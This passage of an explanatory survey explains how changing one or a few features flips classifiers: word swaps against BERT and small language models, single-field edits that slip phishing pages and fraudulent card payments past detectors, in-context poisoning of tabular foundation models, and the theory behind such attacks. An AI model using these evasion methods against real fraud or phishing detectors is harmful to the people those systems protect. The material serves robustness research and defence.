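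It may also be too low. The raters didn't judge the unaltered sentences, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with the original labels on those. In the HotFlip experiment, people who sorted unaltered AG News items into topics agreed with the official label only 87.5% of the time, close to the 87% here. Some of the apparent changes in meaning could just be disagreement about which topic a story belongs to.

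The altered sentences scored about 3.4 out of 5 for fluency, where 3 means a sentence has some grammatical errors but is still understandable.

How often a classifier's answer can be flipped depends heavily on which replacements are allowed. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, requiring the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could flip the classifier's answer on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. They used a different network and a gradient-based search that may have missed some changes, but most of the gap between 2% and over 80% must come from the stricter rule. In one of the 41, changing "good" to "terrific" in a scathing review made the classifier call it positive.

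### Retraining against one-word changes

Xu and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on altered sentences with their original labels. Half of each training batch consisted of sentences with one-word changes chosen using the gradient. The other half mixed unaltered sentences, sentences with random one-word changes, and sentences with inserted words typical of another class. The table gives SP-Attack's success rate before and after retraining.

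| | News topics | Film reviews (MR) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.7% → 33.7% | 93.5% → 61.8% | 82.1% → 68.8% | 92.1% → 64.4% |
| DistilBERT | 89.9% → 43.1% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 85.1% → 73.0% | 94.2% → 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | 78.7% → 14.9% | 85.9% → 26.9% | 68.1% → 70.8% | 86.1% → 32.3% |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa is a version with improved training. The retraining worked well on news and hate speech but didn't help in two of the six film-review tests. Accuracy on unaltered text fell little, if at all. For BERT, it rose from 93.7% to 94.3% on news and fell from 87.7% to 87.5% on the MR reviews.

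The improvement in ρ is misleading for film reviews because BERT mostly learned to resist changes to reviews it had already seen. On training sentences, its ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8%, which leaves about 40 words per sentence that can flip the answer. On test sentences, ρ rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%, which leaves more than 3,000 such words per sentence.

The protection was also fairly specific to one-word attacks. CLARE's success rate on news fell from 32.6% to 19.0% when it could change only one word, but only from 84.4% to 81.4% when it could change several.

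### Language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by asking a large language model, a network trained to continue text, to name the topic or sentiment. Xu and colleagues left these models for later work, and no one seems to have tried their unrestricted one-word attack on them. Several later studies attacked small language models by replacing words with synonyms, and their results give some idea of how often changing one word changes the answer.

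Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, allowed up to five synonym swaps and guided the search by prompting the model for its confidence. The attack changed Llama-3-8B's answer on 19.7% of film reviews and 30.7% of news items, and Mistral-7B's on 17.9% and 38.3%. The same search limited to one swap can't have higher rates. In one review, changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised Llama's score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, which was not enough to change its answer. Changing "look" to "heed" as well raised the score to 0.78. Neither replacement is a close synonym, but a reader would still take the review as praise.

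The attack in *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has access only to the model's answer and is limited to 100 queries per text. It looks for a small group of words that keep the prediction from changing and replaces them with near-synonyms. The table gives the model's ordinary error rate in brackets after each success rate. Qwen2.5 has 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 has 1 billion, both very small for current language models.

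| Texts (average length) | BERT | Qwen2.5, trained for the task | Qwen2.5, instructions only | Gemma 3, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (18 words) | 47.5% (15.0%) | 32.1% (3.0%) | 44.1% (20.3%) | 62.2% (28.5%) |
| Amazon reviews (79 words) | 15.5% (5.8%) | 6.5% (2.9%) | 21.8% (11.5%) | 34.9% (20.3%) |
| Yelp reviews (133 words) | 9.7% (3.5%) | 3.9% (1.7%) | 16.1% (11.0%) | 39.8% (18.3%) |

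The models that work from instructions alone look much more fragile, but part of the difference probably comes from how successes were counted. Liang and colleagues define success as the share of examples misclassified, without specifying whether this includes texts that the model already had wrong before the attack. Every success rate in the study is higher than the corresponding error rate, as one would expect if those texts are included, even on a ten-topic task where Gemma got 80% of the texts wrong before the attack. Gemma's successes on film reviews changed 4.8% of the words on average, which is 0.9 words in an 18-word review. An average below one word suggests that some reviews needed no change because Gemma already had them wrong.

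If the texts that were already wrong do count, the attack succeeded on about 47% of correctly classified film reviews for Gemma and about 30% for both versions of Qwen. The result for the version of Qwen trained for the task is the easiest to interpret, because that model made so few errors before the attack. Successful attacks on it changed about 1.2 words on average, so most changed only one. Replacing one word with a near-synonym is therefore enough to change this model's answer on perhaps a quarter of short film reviews. On reviews of 133 words, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time, even counting successes that changed more than one word, presumably because the other words make the answer clear.

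The gap between that quarter and SP-Attack's 93.5% overstates how much more robust language models are than BERT. BERT's rate in this test was only 47.5%, because the attacker was limited to synonyms and 100 queries. Under the same limits, the trained Qwen did better than BERT on all three kinds of review, but not by a huge margin on the short ones.

Other studies suggest which words matter. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) found no failures when it replaced descriptive words in sentiment tests, such as "stunning" with "gorgeous". Replacing a word for a feeling with a more intense one sometimes changed the answer, as did changing words that indicate gender. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) used a small substitute model to pick out the important words in Polish text, and found that edits to those words needed little computation and were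 unexpectedly good at misleading larger models.

The available tests of frontier models use random typos rather than one chosen change. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changed spacing lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by several points, even for the largest models it tested. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typos at a rate of 0.1 to questions for GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell least on yes/no questions, the closest task in the test to ordinary classification, and most on mathematics problems. Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't help. Typos from neighbouring keys still lowered its average accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier system in the comparison.

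In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a single typo in the most informative word cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 22.6%, while ten typos in less important places cut it by only 9%. A single random typo would presumably do less harm than the one in the most informative word, but a more carefully chosen typo might do more.

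## What happens with tables of records and other kinds of data?

Changing one field of a record can change a classifier's answer, but few studies measure how often this happens. In the clearest single-field test, an attack on phishing detectors got every phishing page past three of six classifiers. In a test on card payments, an attacker who could change three fields changed the answer on 68% of correctly classified payments, averaged over three classifiers. However, many altered records in such tests could not exist in real life, and success rates fall sharply when researchers allow only records that could.

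### Fields are not interchangeable

A record in a table mixes dollars, years, percentages and categories, and an attacker cannot change some of its fields. Pixels, by contrast, all share one scale, and an attacker who can change one can usually change any other. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that the usual idea of a small change makes little sense for tables. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the phone type from Android to iPhone is. Raising a fraudulent payment from $200 to $2,000 is conspicuous, but the attack still matters if it gets past the detector.

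They propose measuring what an attack costs the attacker instead:

cost of the attack = sum of the prices of all the field changes.

If every change has a weight of 1, the total weight of the changes is the L0 distance. A field that the attacker can't alter has an infinite weight, and raising a field's value may have a larger weight than lowering it.

Researchers disagree about which fields an attacker should prefer. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) heavily penalizes changes to the fields that an expert would probably check, which steers the attack towards other fields. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, reject that advice and change the most important fields first. Avoiding the fields an expert would check makes sense if a person reviews the decision; otherwise, it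 makes sense to start with the most important fields.

Fields also constrain one another. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) lists rules for a set of bank marketing records. For example, if the bank has never contacted a client before, the outcome of the previous contact must be "unknown". An attacker who changes the number of earlier contacts from 0 to 1 must therefore change the outcome too, so an attacker limited to one field can make neither change. Other rules have a few exceptions, such as the rule that a client who is a student is also single and no older than 35, which holds in 99.8% of the records.

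Some fields are calculated from others. An applicant who overstates their income on a loan form also changes their debt-to-income and loan-to-income ratios, so one false entry can change three fields of the record.

### A small credit-scoring tree

Many classifiers for records are decision trees or sums of decision trees. A very small tree for loans might have these rules:

1. If the applicant's debts are more than 40% of their income, refuse.
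2. Otherwise, if their income is at least $30,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if they have been in their job for at least five years, approve. If not, refuse.

The tree's output is "refuse" for an applicant with an income of $29,500, debts of 35% of income and two years in the job. Raising the stated income by $500 changes the output to "approve". Raising it by $499 changes nothing, and raising it by $20,000 has the same effect as raising it by $500. The gradient is zero on both sides of the $30,000 threshold, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the input.

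The smallest number of fields an attacker must change to alter a single tree's output is easy to compute. Each leaf, or final decision, covers a box of records defined by a permitted range for each field. To reach a leaf, the attacker must change every field whose value lies outside its range, so the answer is the lowest count of such fields among the leaves with the wanted output. The applicant above is one field away from both approving leaves. Someone with debts of 55%, an income of $25,000 and two years in the job is two fields away, because both approving leaves also require debts of 40% or less. If the attacker can't alter a field, leaves that require changing it are excluded. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) uses the same boxes to find the smallest change that alters a tree's output, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

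A decision tree's output can be much easier to change in one direction than in the other. In this example, raising the debt ratio above 40% turns any approval into a refusal, however strong the rest of the application is.

### Adding up many trees

Most practical systems add up or average the outputs of many trees, which weakens the effect of crossing a single threshold but not necessarily the effect of changing a single field. Suppose 100 one-split trees vote on an application, with 40 votes for approval and 60 against. If each tree uses a different field, the attacker must change 11 fields to get a majority. But if 30 of the trees voting against use the debt ratio, lowering that one field far enough makes the vote 70 to 30 in favour.

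For one-split trees, the smallest flipping set can be found exactly. Each tree depends on a single field, so the trees can be grouped by field and each group's total calculated separately. The gain from a field is the best total its group can reach minus the current total. In this example, the application succeeds if the overall score is above zero:

| Field | Current total | Best possible total | Gain |
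|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.9 | +0.5 | 1.4 |
| Income | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Years in job | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The score is −1.9, and no single field can raise it above zero. Changing the two fields with the largest gains raises it by 2.3, to +0.4. As in the linear example at the start, taking the largest gains first always gives the smallest set. If the attacker can't change the debt ratio, the application fails even if all three other fields are changed, because together they add only 1.8.

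Prices make the calculation harder because the attacker now needs the cheapest set of fields whose gains exceed 1.9. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, and no known method solves every case quickly. L1 and L2 limits cause the same difficulty, because crossing a threshold uses up more distance in some fields than in others. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact checking of one-split trees is NP-complete under such limits, so it too has no known method that is always fast. Limiting only the number of changed fields avoids this difficulty.

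With deeper trees, it becomes hard to work out even how many fields an attacker must change. A tree may add a point only if income is high and the applicant has been in the job for five years, so changing either field alone may do nothing. The effect of changing several fields is then no longer the sum of their separate effects. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that checking robustness under an L0 limit is still hard, even for ensembles restricted to keep the thresholds of different trees far apart.

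Checking single fields still takes little computation, however deep the trees are. The score can change only when a field crosses a threshold, so testing one value in each interval between thresholds is enough. A model with 5,000 thresholds in total needs about 5,000 tests per record, and the answer is exact. No published study appears to have done this for a large set of real records and reported the share whose classification can be flipped by changing one field.

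In the closest work, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) choose certain fields in advance, such as gender or age, and divide all possible inputs into regions at the trees' thresholds. They then count the regions in which changing only those fields can move the score by more than a set amount. They tested the method on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, each with 10 to 100 trees, and confirmed that regularisation, which discourages overly complex models, lowers the count. Every region counts equally, including those where no real person's record would fall, so the count doesn't measure how many actual applicants could flip their result.

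### Changing exactly one field

An early single-field attack targeted loan grades. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, used 421,095 applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an online lender that grades loans from A to G. They had no access to the lender's model, so they trained a neural network to predict the grade from 50 fields, with 94.46% accuracy. Moving to an adjacent grade can change the interest rate by two to five percentage points.

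The researchers changed each numerical field by a fixed percentage to find the one that caused the most errors across the dataset, which was the loan-to-income ratio. They then changed only that field in every record. They say the attack performed "quite well" and report significantly better results with a second field, but they show the success rates only as curves on a graph. They highlight that 95% of inputs were misclassified after an average change of 1.3% per feature, but do not identify this as a single-field result.

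Changing one field could probably affect the classifier more than it did in this attack, which changed the same field for every applicant and only by a small percentage. But the attack changed only the debt-to-income ratio, while a real applicant who misstated their income would change both their income and the ratio.

For their attack on phishing detectors, Gressel and colleagues collected 138,473 phishing pages and 210,266 legitimate ones. They described each page with 52 fields, such as the number of links and the length of the text. The attack ranks the fields by importance and moves the values of the top n towards those of the average legitimate page. The attacker needs to know the fields and their average values but nothing about the classifier.

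With n = 1, the attack achieved a 100% success rate against logistic regression and two neural networks. Its success rate is the fall in the share of phishing pages detected, divided by the share detected before the attack, so 100% means that the classifier no longer caught any. The three tree-based classifiers held up better, and the attack did best against them when it changed 20 to 25 fields:

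| Classifier | Phishing pages detected before | Detected after the best attack | Fields changed in that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 96.1% | 1.3% | 25 |
| XGBoost, a sum of trees | 97.0% | 0.4% | 20 |
| Random forest, an average of trees | 97.5% | 3.7% | 21 |

One likely reason for the difference is how the classifiers respond to extreme values. The attack could raise a field up to the highest value in the training data, and a few web pages have enormous numbers of links. A logistic regression score keeps changing as the link count rises, while a tree's output stops changing once the count passes the last threshold.

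Despite these results, trees may still be vulnerable to single-field changes, because the attack can miss a threshold that a full search would find. It always moves a field in the same direction, and it spreads a fixed total change over the n fields.

The 100% rate also applies only to edited records. Adding links to a real page adds text and code too, which changes other fields in the page's record. Gressel and colleagues therefore built altered pages that looked the same as the originals, using only changes they could hide in the code. The average success rate against the classifiers fell to 13.05% according to their abstract, or 52% according to their introduction.

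### Changing a few fields at a price

Using a set of about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent, Kireev and colleagues tested an attack that can change only the card type, the email domain and the type of device. The attack repeatedly makes the single change that raises the classifier's score most per dollar. It changed the answer on 45% of correctly classified payments with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. These figures are averages over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet.

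The average combines very different success rates. The attack could change TabNet's classification of almost every payment, while its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. But logistic regression classified only 62% of unaltered payments correctly, so its resistance to the attack is a weak reason to choose it.

Taking the attacker's profit into account can greatly lower an attack's success rate. In a second test, on Twitter accounts, the attack could make 87% of correctly classified accounts change class when there was no limit on cost, but only 22% when it had to cost no more than it earned. On the card payments, the same condition lowered the rate much less, from 68% to 56%.

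Removing the changeable fields from the model would stop these attacks, but it would also reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. Average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card payments and only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter accounts.

### Keeping the altered record possible

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the rules between fields matter. Their attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack to records, ruling out changes to the least useful fields one at a time. It can change a categorical field to any category, but it can move a numerical field by at most a thirtieth of its range. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical rules, then repairs the record to obey about 5,000 rules extracted from the data.

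The attack was tested against TabNet and a plain neural network on three datasets: phishing pages, bank clients and Adult, a set of census records labelled by income. In the table, "possible" means the altered record obeys the rules. The numbers of changed fields are averages over records that were both misclassified and possible.

| Network and dataset | Misclassified, no repair | Misclassified and possible, no repair | Fields changed | Misclassified and possible, after repair | Fields changed |
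|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, phishing (10 fields) | 94.0% | 47.4% | 2.07 | 58.5% | 3.07 |
| Plain, bank (11 fields) | 78.1% | 16.0% | 2.90 | 27.3% | 4.07 |
| Plain, Adult (13 fields) | 87.5% | 20.4% | 2.32 | 32.4% | 3.19 |
| TabNet, phishing | 83.7% | 30.0% | 3.28 | 44.1% | 3.70 |
| TabNet, bank | 52.5% | 9.2% | 2.52 | 17.6% | 4.58 |
| TabNet, Adult | 82.0% | 22.0% | 1.35 | 43.7% | 3.81 |

Most of the successful attacks on the bank and Adult records produced records that broke the rules. Repairing these records made more attacks succeed, but it required changing more fields so that the rest of the record matched. For TabNet on the Adult data, the average number of changed fields rose from 1.35 to 3.81, so an attack that seems to need one change may need three or four.

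The average of 1.35 suggests, but doesn't prove, that changing one field was often enough. The success rates include records that the network misclassified before the attack (4% to 14% of the total), and some of these may have needed no change. The rules are also imperfect, as 15.3% of genuine Adult test records break at least one.

A raw success rate can be misleading. When PGD, the standard image attack, ignored the rules that records must follow, it fooled the plain network on 100% of phishing records, but only 0.3% of the altered records were possible.

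Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried making the changes on 11 real phishing pages and got up to about 55% of them past the detector. In one case, they changed only three fields, two of them counts that moved by one. Using the extracted rules worked no better in this test than keeping the number of changed fields low, presumably because a record that stays close to a real one is less likely to contradict itself.

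### Attacks that change many fields slightly

Much of the research on tabular data uses attacks that can change every field, so their success rates are poor evidence of what changing one field can do. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran five such attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks, using 11 datasets. On the eight datasets with only numerical fields, three of the attacks usually changed 80% to 100% of the fields. The other two changed fewer. One of them, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, changed 5% to 28% (roughly 3 to 14) of the 50 fields in a physics dataset.

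The other three datasets also had categorical fields. Against the neural networks, four of the five attacks changed almost only numerical fields. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, they changed at most 1% of the categorical values. The fifth, PGD, changed about half of them.

Categorical fields are vulnerable too, although these attacks were designed to make small adjustments to pixels and a category can't change by a small amount. The three fields in the card-payment test were all categorical, and changing them flipped the classifier's decision on most of the payments.

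Tests of credit models have been more realistic, though they still haven't limited how many fields an attack can change. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) restricted their attacks on LendingClub data to fields an applicant can alter. They found that training a model on gradient-based attacks gave it little protection against random corruption of the same fields.

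Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of classifier, are large networks pretrained mostly on artificial tables. They classify a record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied as context. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of them on LendingClub records with 28 fields, while respecting nine rules that relate the fields to each other. Robust accuracy, measured only on records of the class under attack, was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. The attack limited the total size of the change rather than the number of fields, so the comparison might differ if the attack could change only one or two fields.

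An attacker who can tamper with the context can change a prediction without changing the record being classified. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) added a copy of the target record to the context with the wrong label. One such row flipped most of the previously correct predictions, and three flipped almost all of them. Copies with the right label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the effect. Adding a row changes the data the model uses but not the features of the target record, so this is not a few-feature attack.

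### Malware, 3D scans and graphs

Android malware detectors often describe an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. Drebin, a widely used collection of apps, has about 545,000 such features. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network trained on this collection. They added at most 20 features per app and removed none, since removing one might stop the app from working. The attack misled the network on 63% of the malicious apps. A typical app has only some dozens of these features, so adding 20 is a large change for one app, even though 20 is a tiny share of 545,000.

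In a 3D scan, the natural unit to change is a point, which has three coordinates. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, fooled popular networks almost 100% of the time by moving a single point. Some of these networks summarise a scan by taking the highest value of each internal measurement over all the points, so one point in an unusual position can replace many of those values. In a graph, such as a social network, the unit can be a node. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, changed how a network classified one node by altering a different node, even when the attacker couldn't choose which one to alter. A node may have hundreds of features, so a single-node attack can change far more values than a single-field attack on a record.

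## Why can so few features be enough?

No single theory explains why changing one pixel or one word can be enough to change a classifier's prediction. The general theorems about high-dimensional inputs guarantee a different prediction only if the attacker is allowed to change dozens of features, or a few by any amount. Real networks can be fooled by smaller changes. The most likely reasons are that many inputs lie close to a decision boundary and that ordinary networks do little to limit how much one feature can add to a score.

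### A majority vote of 1,001 bits

Suppose an input consists of 1,001 bits, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and the classifier outputs whichever value is more common. Every bit counts equally. An attacker who can flip one bit can change the output if the split is 501 to 500, which happens for about 5% of inputs. With up to 11 flips, the attacker can change the output whenever the more common value appears at most 511 times, which is true of about 51% of inputs. With up to 31 flips, the attacker can change the output for about 95% of inputs.

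The number of 1s has a standard deviation of √1,001 / 2, or about 16, so nearly all inputs lie within a few dozen flips of a tie, even though a vote of 1,001 to 0 is possible. This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds half of the inputs is only a short distance from almost all the other inputs.

| Bits | Inputs that one change flips | Changes needed to flip half of all inputs | Share of the bits |
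|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 16% | 4 | 4% |
| 1,001 | 5% | 11 | 1.1% |
| 10,001 | 1.6% | 34 | 0.34% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.16% | 338 | 0.03% |

The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of bits, so it becomes a tiny share of the input as the input grows. But a single change is also enough less often. Concentration can therefore explain why changing 1% of the features might be enough in a large input, but it doesn't explain well why changing one feature is enough.

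The majority vote is also the hardest case for the attacker. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a theorem from the 1960s about sets of bit strings. By this theorem, the sets of a given size with the fewest close neighbours are "Hamming balls", which contain every string within some distance of a centre. The inputs on which the majority vote outputs 1 form a Hamming ball around the string of all 1s. So no classifier that splits these inputs evenly is more robust to 11 changes, and many are far less robust. For example, if a classifier just outputs the first bit, an attacker can change its output on every input by flipping that bit.

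A changed answer in this example isn't necessarily an error, because if the true class is the majority value, it changes too. Diochnos and colleagues avoid this by counting only altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and by starting from a classifier that is already wrong on 1% of inputs. For n bits, about 1.17√n changes are then enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and 2.34√n are enough for 99%. With 1,001 bits, that is 37 and 74 changes.

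*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the square-root result from bits to any features that are independent of one another. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) showed that an efficient algorithm can find such changes, so a defender in this setting can't rely on the search being too slow.

### From random bits to images

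Pixels are neither coin tosses nor independent. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that makes some allowance for this. Take inputs with n features between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. For a random member of that class, the chance that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by at most k changes is at least

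1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n).

U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 if the members of the class are spread evenly over all possible inputs, and 2 if they are spread evenly over half of those inputs.

The proof starts with the inputs that the classifier puts in other classes, which fill at least half of the space. By a geometric inequality, all but a fraction 2 × exp(−k²/n) of the space lies within k changes of these inputs. Only the remaining inputs are safe. The class is at most U times as dense there as it would be if spread evenly over the space, so at most U times that fraction of its members can be safe.

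For a grey image of 1,024 pixels and U = 1, the guarantee passes 50% at 38 changed pixels, but it weakens quickly as U grows. If each pixel in a class only takes values within a band that covers 90% of its range, U is at least (1/0.9)^1,024, a number with 47 digits, and the guarantee doesn't reach 50% until the attacker can change 335 pixels, a third of the image. If the bands cover half of the range, it takes 854 pixels, and if they cover less than about 37%, there is no guarantee. The square-root rule therefore needs data spread almost evenly over all possible inputs. Photographs are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

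Shafahi and colleagues similarly argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels and compared them with CIFAR-10 photographs. Once enlarged, the digits matched the photographs in having ten classes and about 3,100 numbers per image, but the photographs were far easier to attack under an L2 limit, with or without adversarial training. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover images or voices. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which improved the bounds for efficient attacks, repeats this caution.

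Even under ideal assumptions, the guarantee requires more changes than real attacks do. Changing five pixels is enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify almost every image. Concentration may limit how robust any classifier can be, but ordinary networks are far less robust than that limit allows.

### Twenty cuts and a million cells

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, one that makes no assumption about where the data lies. They also wanted to explain targeted attacks. Concentration doesn't explain these, because it shows at most that some boundary is nearby, and the class on the other side may not be the one the attacker wants.

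They begin with m hyperplanes, or flat cuts, that divide the space of inputs into cells. Each cut has a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the sign of the score shows which side of the cut an input is on. The m signs together identify the input's cell. Twenty cuts can produce 2^20 cells, or about a million, and the classifier may assign any label to each cell.

Changing a feature moves all m scores at once, each at its own rate. The theorem concerns these rates:

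*If some combination of at most k features moves the m scores in directions that match the signs of the target cell, then the attacker can get from any point in any cell to the target cell by changing at most k features.*

To prove it, let s be the list of scores at the starting point and r the list of rates for the combination. After a move of size c, the scores are s + c × r. Since s is fixed and c × r has the right signs and grows with c, the scores also have the right signs once c is large enough.

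Suppose an input has scores of 2, −1 and 3 on three cuts, and the target cell requires negative, positive and positive scores. Each unit added to one feature changes the scores by −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 1 unit gives 1.5, −0.8 and 3.1, which leaves the input in its original cell, but adding 6 gives −1, 0.2 and 3.6, which moves it into the target cell.

Shamir and colleagues then estimated how many features an input must have before such combinations are likely to exist. They assumed that the signs of the rates are random and independent. With 20 cuts there are about a million sign patterns, so an attacker who can change only one feature needs about a million features to choose from. (Lowering a feature reverses all its signs, so half a million should be enough for the odds they had in mind.)

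Two features help much more, because the attacker can mix them in any ratio. As the ratio varies, the signs flip one after another, and each pair of features passes through 2m = 40 patterns. An input with 250 features has 31,125 pairs, which makes 1.2 million patterns, slightly more than the number of cells. The general estimate for k changes is that the number of features should exceed

2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k),

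which gives 229 for m = 20 and k = 2. From this, Shamir and colleagues concluded that changing two features is typically enough to move between any two of the million cells once the input has more than about 250 features.

Their experiment gives weaker support with 250 features. The pairs would cover about 70% of the cells if they produced independent patterns, but in a random example they covered about 35%. Pairs that share a feature overlap a good deal because each passes through patterns that differ from that feature's own pattern in a single sign, and only 20 such patterns exist for the feature's 249 pairs. Coverage still rises quickly towards 100% as the number of features grows, so the estimate is off by a modest factor and the idea still holds. In images, though, neighbouring pixels probably have similar effects on the scores, so 1,000 pixels would offer less variety than 1,000 random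 features.

The lack of any limit on the size of a change is a much bigger problem. Without a limit, the attack is easy even against a standard linear classifier that scores each of ten classes and picks the highest. Raising a feature far enough makes the class with the largest weight on it win, and lowering it far enough does the same for the class with the smallest weight. If the weights are random, one feature in five can produce a given target class.

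Daniely and Schacham (2020) made this objection with a simple example in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a classifier has n features that range from −1 to 1, no weight larger than 1/√n, and a score of at least 1. With 1,024 features, no weight is larger than 1/32, so an attacker who changes only one feature must move it by at least 32 to bring the score down to 0, but the feature's whole range is only 2. An attacker who stays within that range can lower the score by at most 1/16 per feature, and so must change at least 16 features. In general, the attacker must change at least √n / 2 features, so the minimum again grows with the square root of the number of features.

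Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis doesn't directly apply to images, whose values have limits, and left open the trade-off between the number of changes and their size.

### Following a path through a network

To extend the idea to deep networks, Shamir and colleagues used an algorithm. They considered networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that its scores follow one linear formula until some unit switches on or off, and then another. For a network with m classes, the algorithm works like this:

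1. Pick any input from the wanted class, for example a picture of a 3. Draw a straight line from the original input to this one, and record the network's m scores along the way. The scores trace a path with many bends.
2. Choose m features of the original input to change, and freeze all the others.
3. Near the current input, the m scores depend linearly on the m features. Solve these m equations to find the change that moves the scores along the recorded path.
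4. Make that change until a unit switches or the path bends. Then solve the new equations, and continue until the scores match those of the picture of a 3.

Suppose a classifier has two classes. Increasing pixel A by 1 raises the first class's score by 2 and does not change the second's, while increasing pixel B by 1 raises both scores by 1. To lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1, the attacker can increase B by 1 and decrease A by 1.

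The algorithm may adjust the same m features thousands of times, but the final L0 distance is still at most m. The argument doesn't work for L2 distance, since many small steps can add up to a large distance.

The algorithm can fail in several ways. The equations may have no solution, but Shamir and colleagues dismiss this case because it has zero probability for a random matrix. The path may also bounce back at a point where a unit switches, or take smaller and smaller steps towards a point it never gets past. Allowing one more feature, m + 1 in total, gives the algorithm a choice of directions and lets it avoid the bounces. No one has proved that it always avoids the shrinking steps.

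They tested the method on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images and took a picture of a 7. By changing only those 11 pixels, they could make the network output any other digit. When the target was a 3, the altered picture matched all ten target scores to two decimal places, including 18.69 for "3" and 4.52 for "7". With 10 pixels, the algorithm found no solution.

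This confirms that the method can work, but only for one picture and one small network, and after many failed runs. The analysis also allows pixel values outside the range from black to white. The greedy attack by Papernot and colleagues stayed within that range and changed 32 pixels on average to produce a chosen wrong digit, though a better search would probably have needed fewer.

The figure of 11 is consistent with the success of one-pixel attacks, because the algorithm has a much harder task. It must meet ten conditions at once, setting each of the ten scores to a chosen value. An untargeted attack has to meet only one, pushing the margin below zero, and one well-placed pixel may be enough for that. Even a targeted attack only has to give the wanted class the highest score. In a rare example from Su and colleagues, a one-pixel change could get a picture of a dog classified as any of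 the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

The number of classes is therefore a poor guide to how many changes a real attack needs. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the theory suggests about 1,000 colour values. In practice, changing 50 pixels, or at most 150 colour values, is enough to fool an ordinary network on almost every image when any wrong class counts as success.

Shamir and colleagues also conjectured that adversarial training can't get rid of few-feature attacks, since the trained network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. When pixel values must stay within the valid range, however, networks trained against small L∞ or L2 changes withstand about four times as many changed pixels on CIFAR-10 as ordinary networks do.

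### How one pixel spreads through the layers

A geometric argument doesn't show what happens inside a network when a pixel changes. Vargas and Su looked at this with what they call propagation maps. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, with one grid per filter. They ran the network on the original and the altered image, subtracted one set of feature maps from the other, and kept the largest difference at each position:

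P(a, b) = max over all filters k of |F_k(a, b) − F′_k(a, b)|,

where F_k and F′_k are the feature maps of filter k for the two images. A second version takes the average over the filters instead of the maximum.

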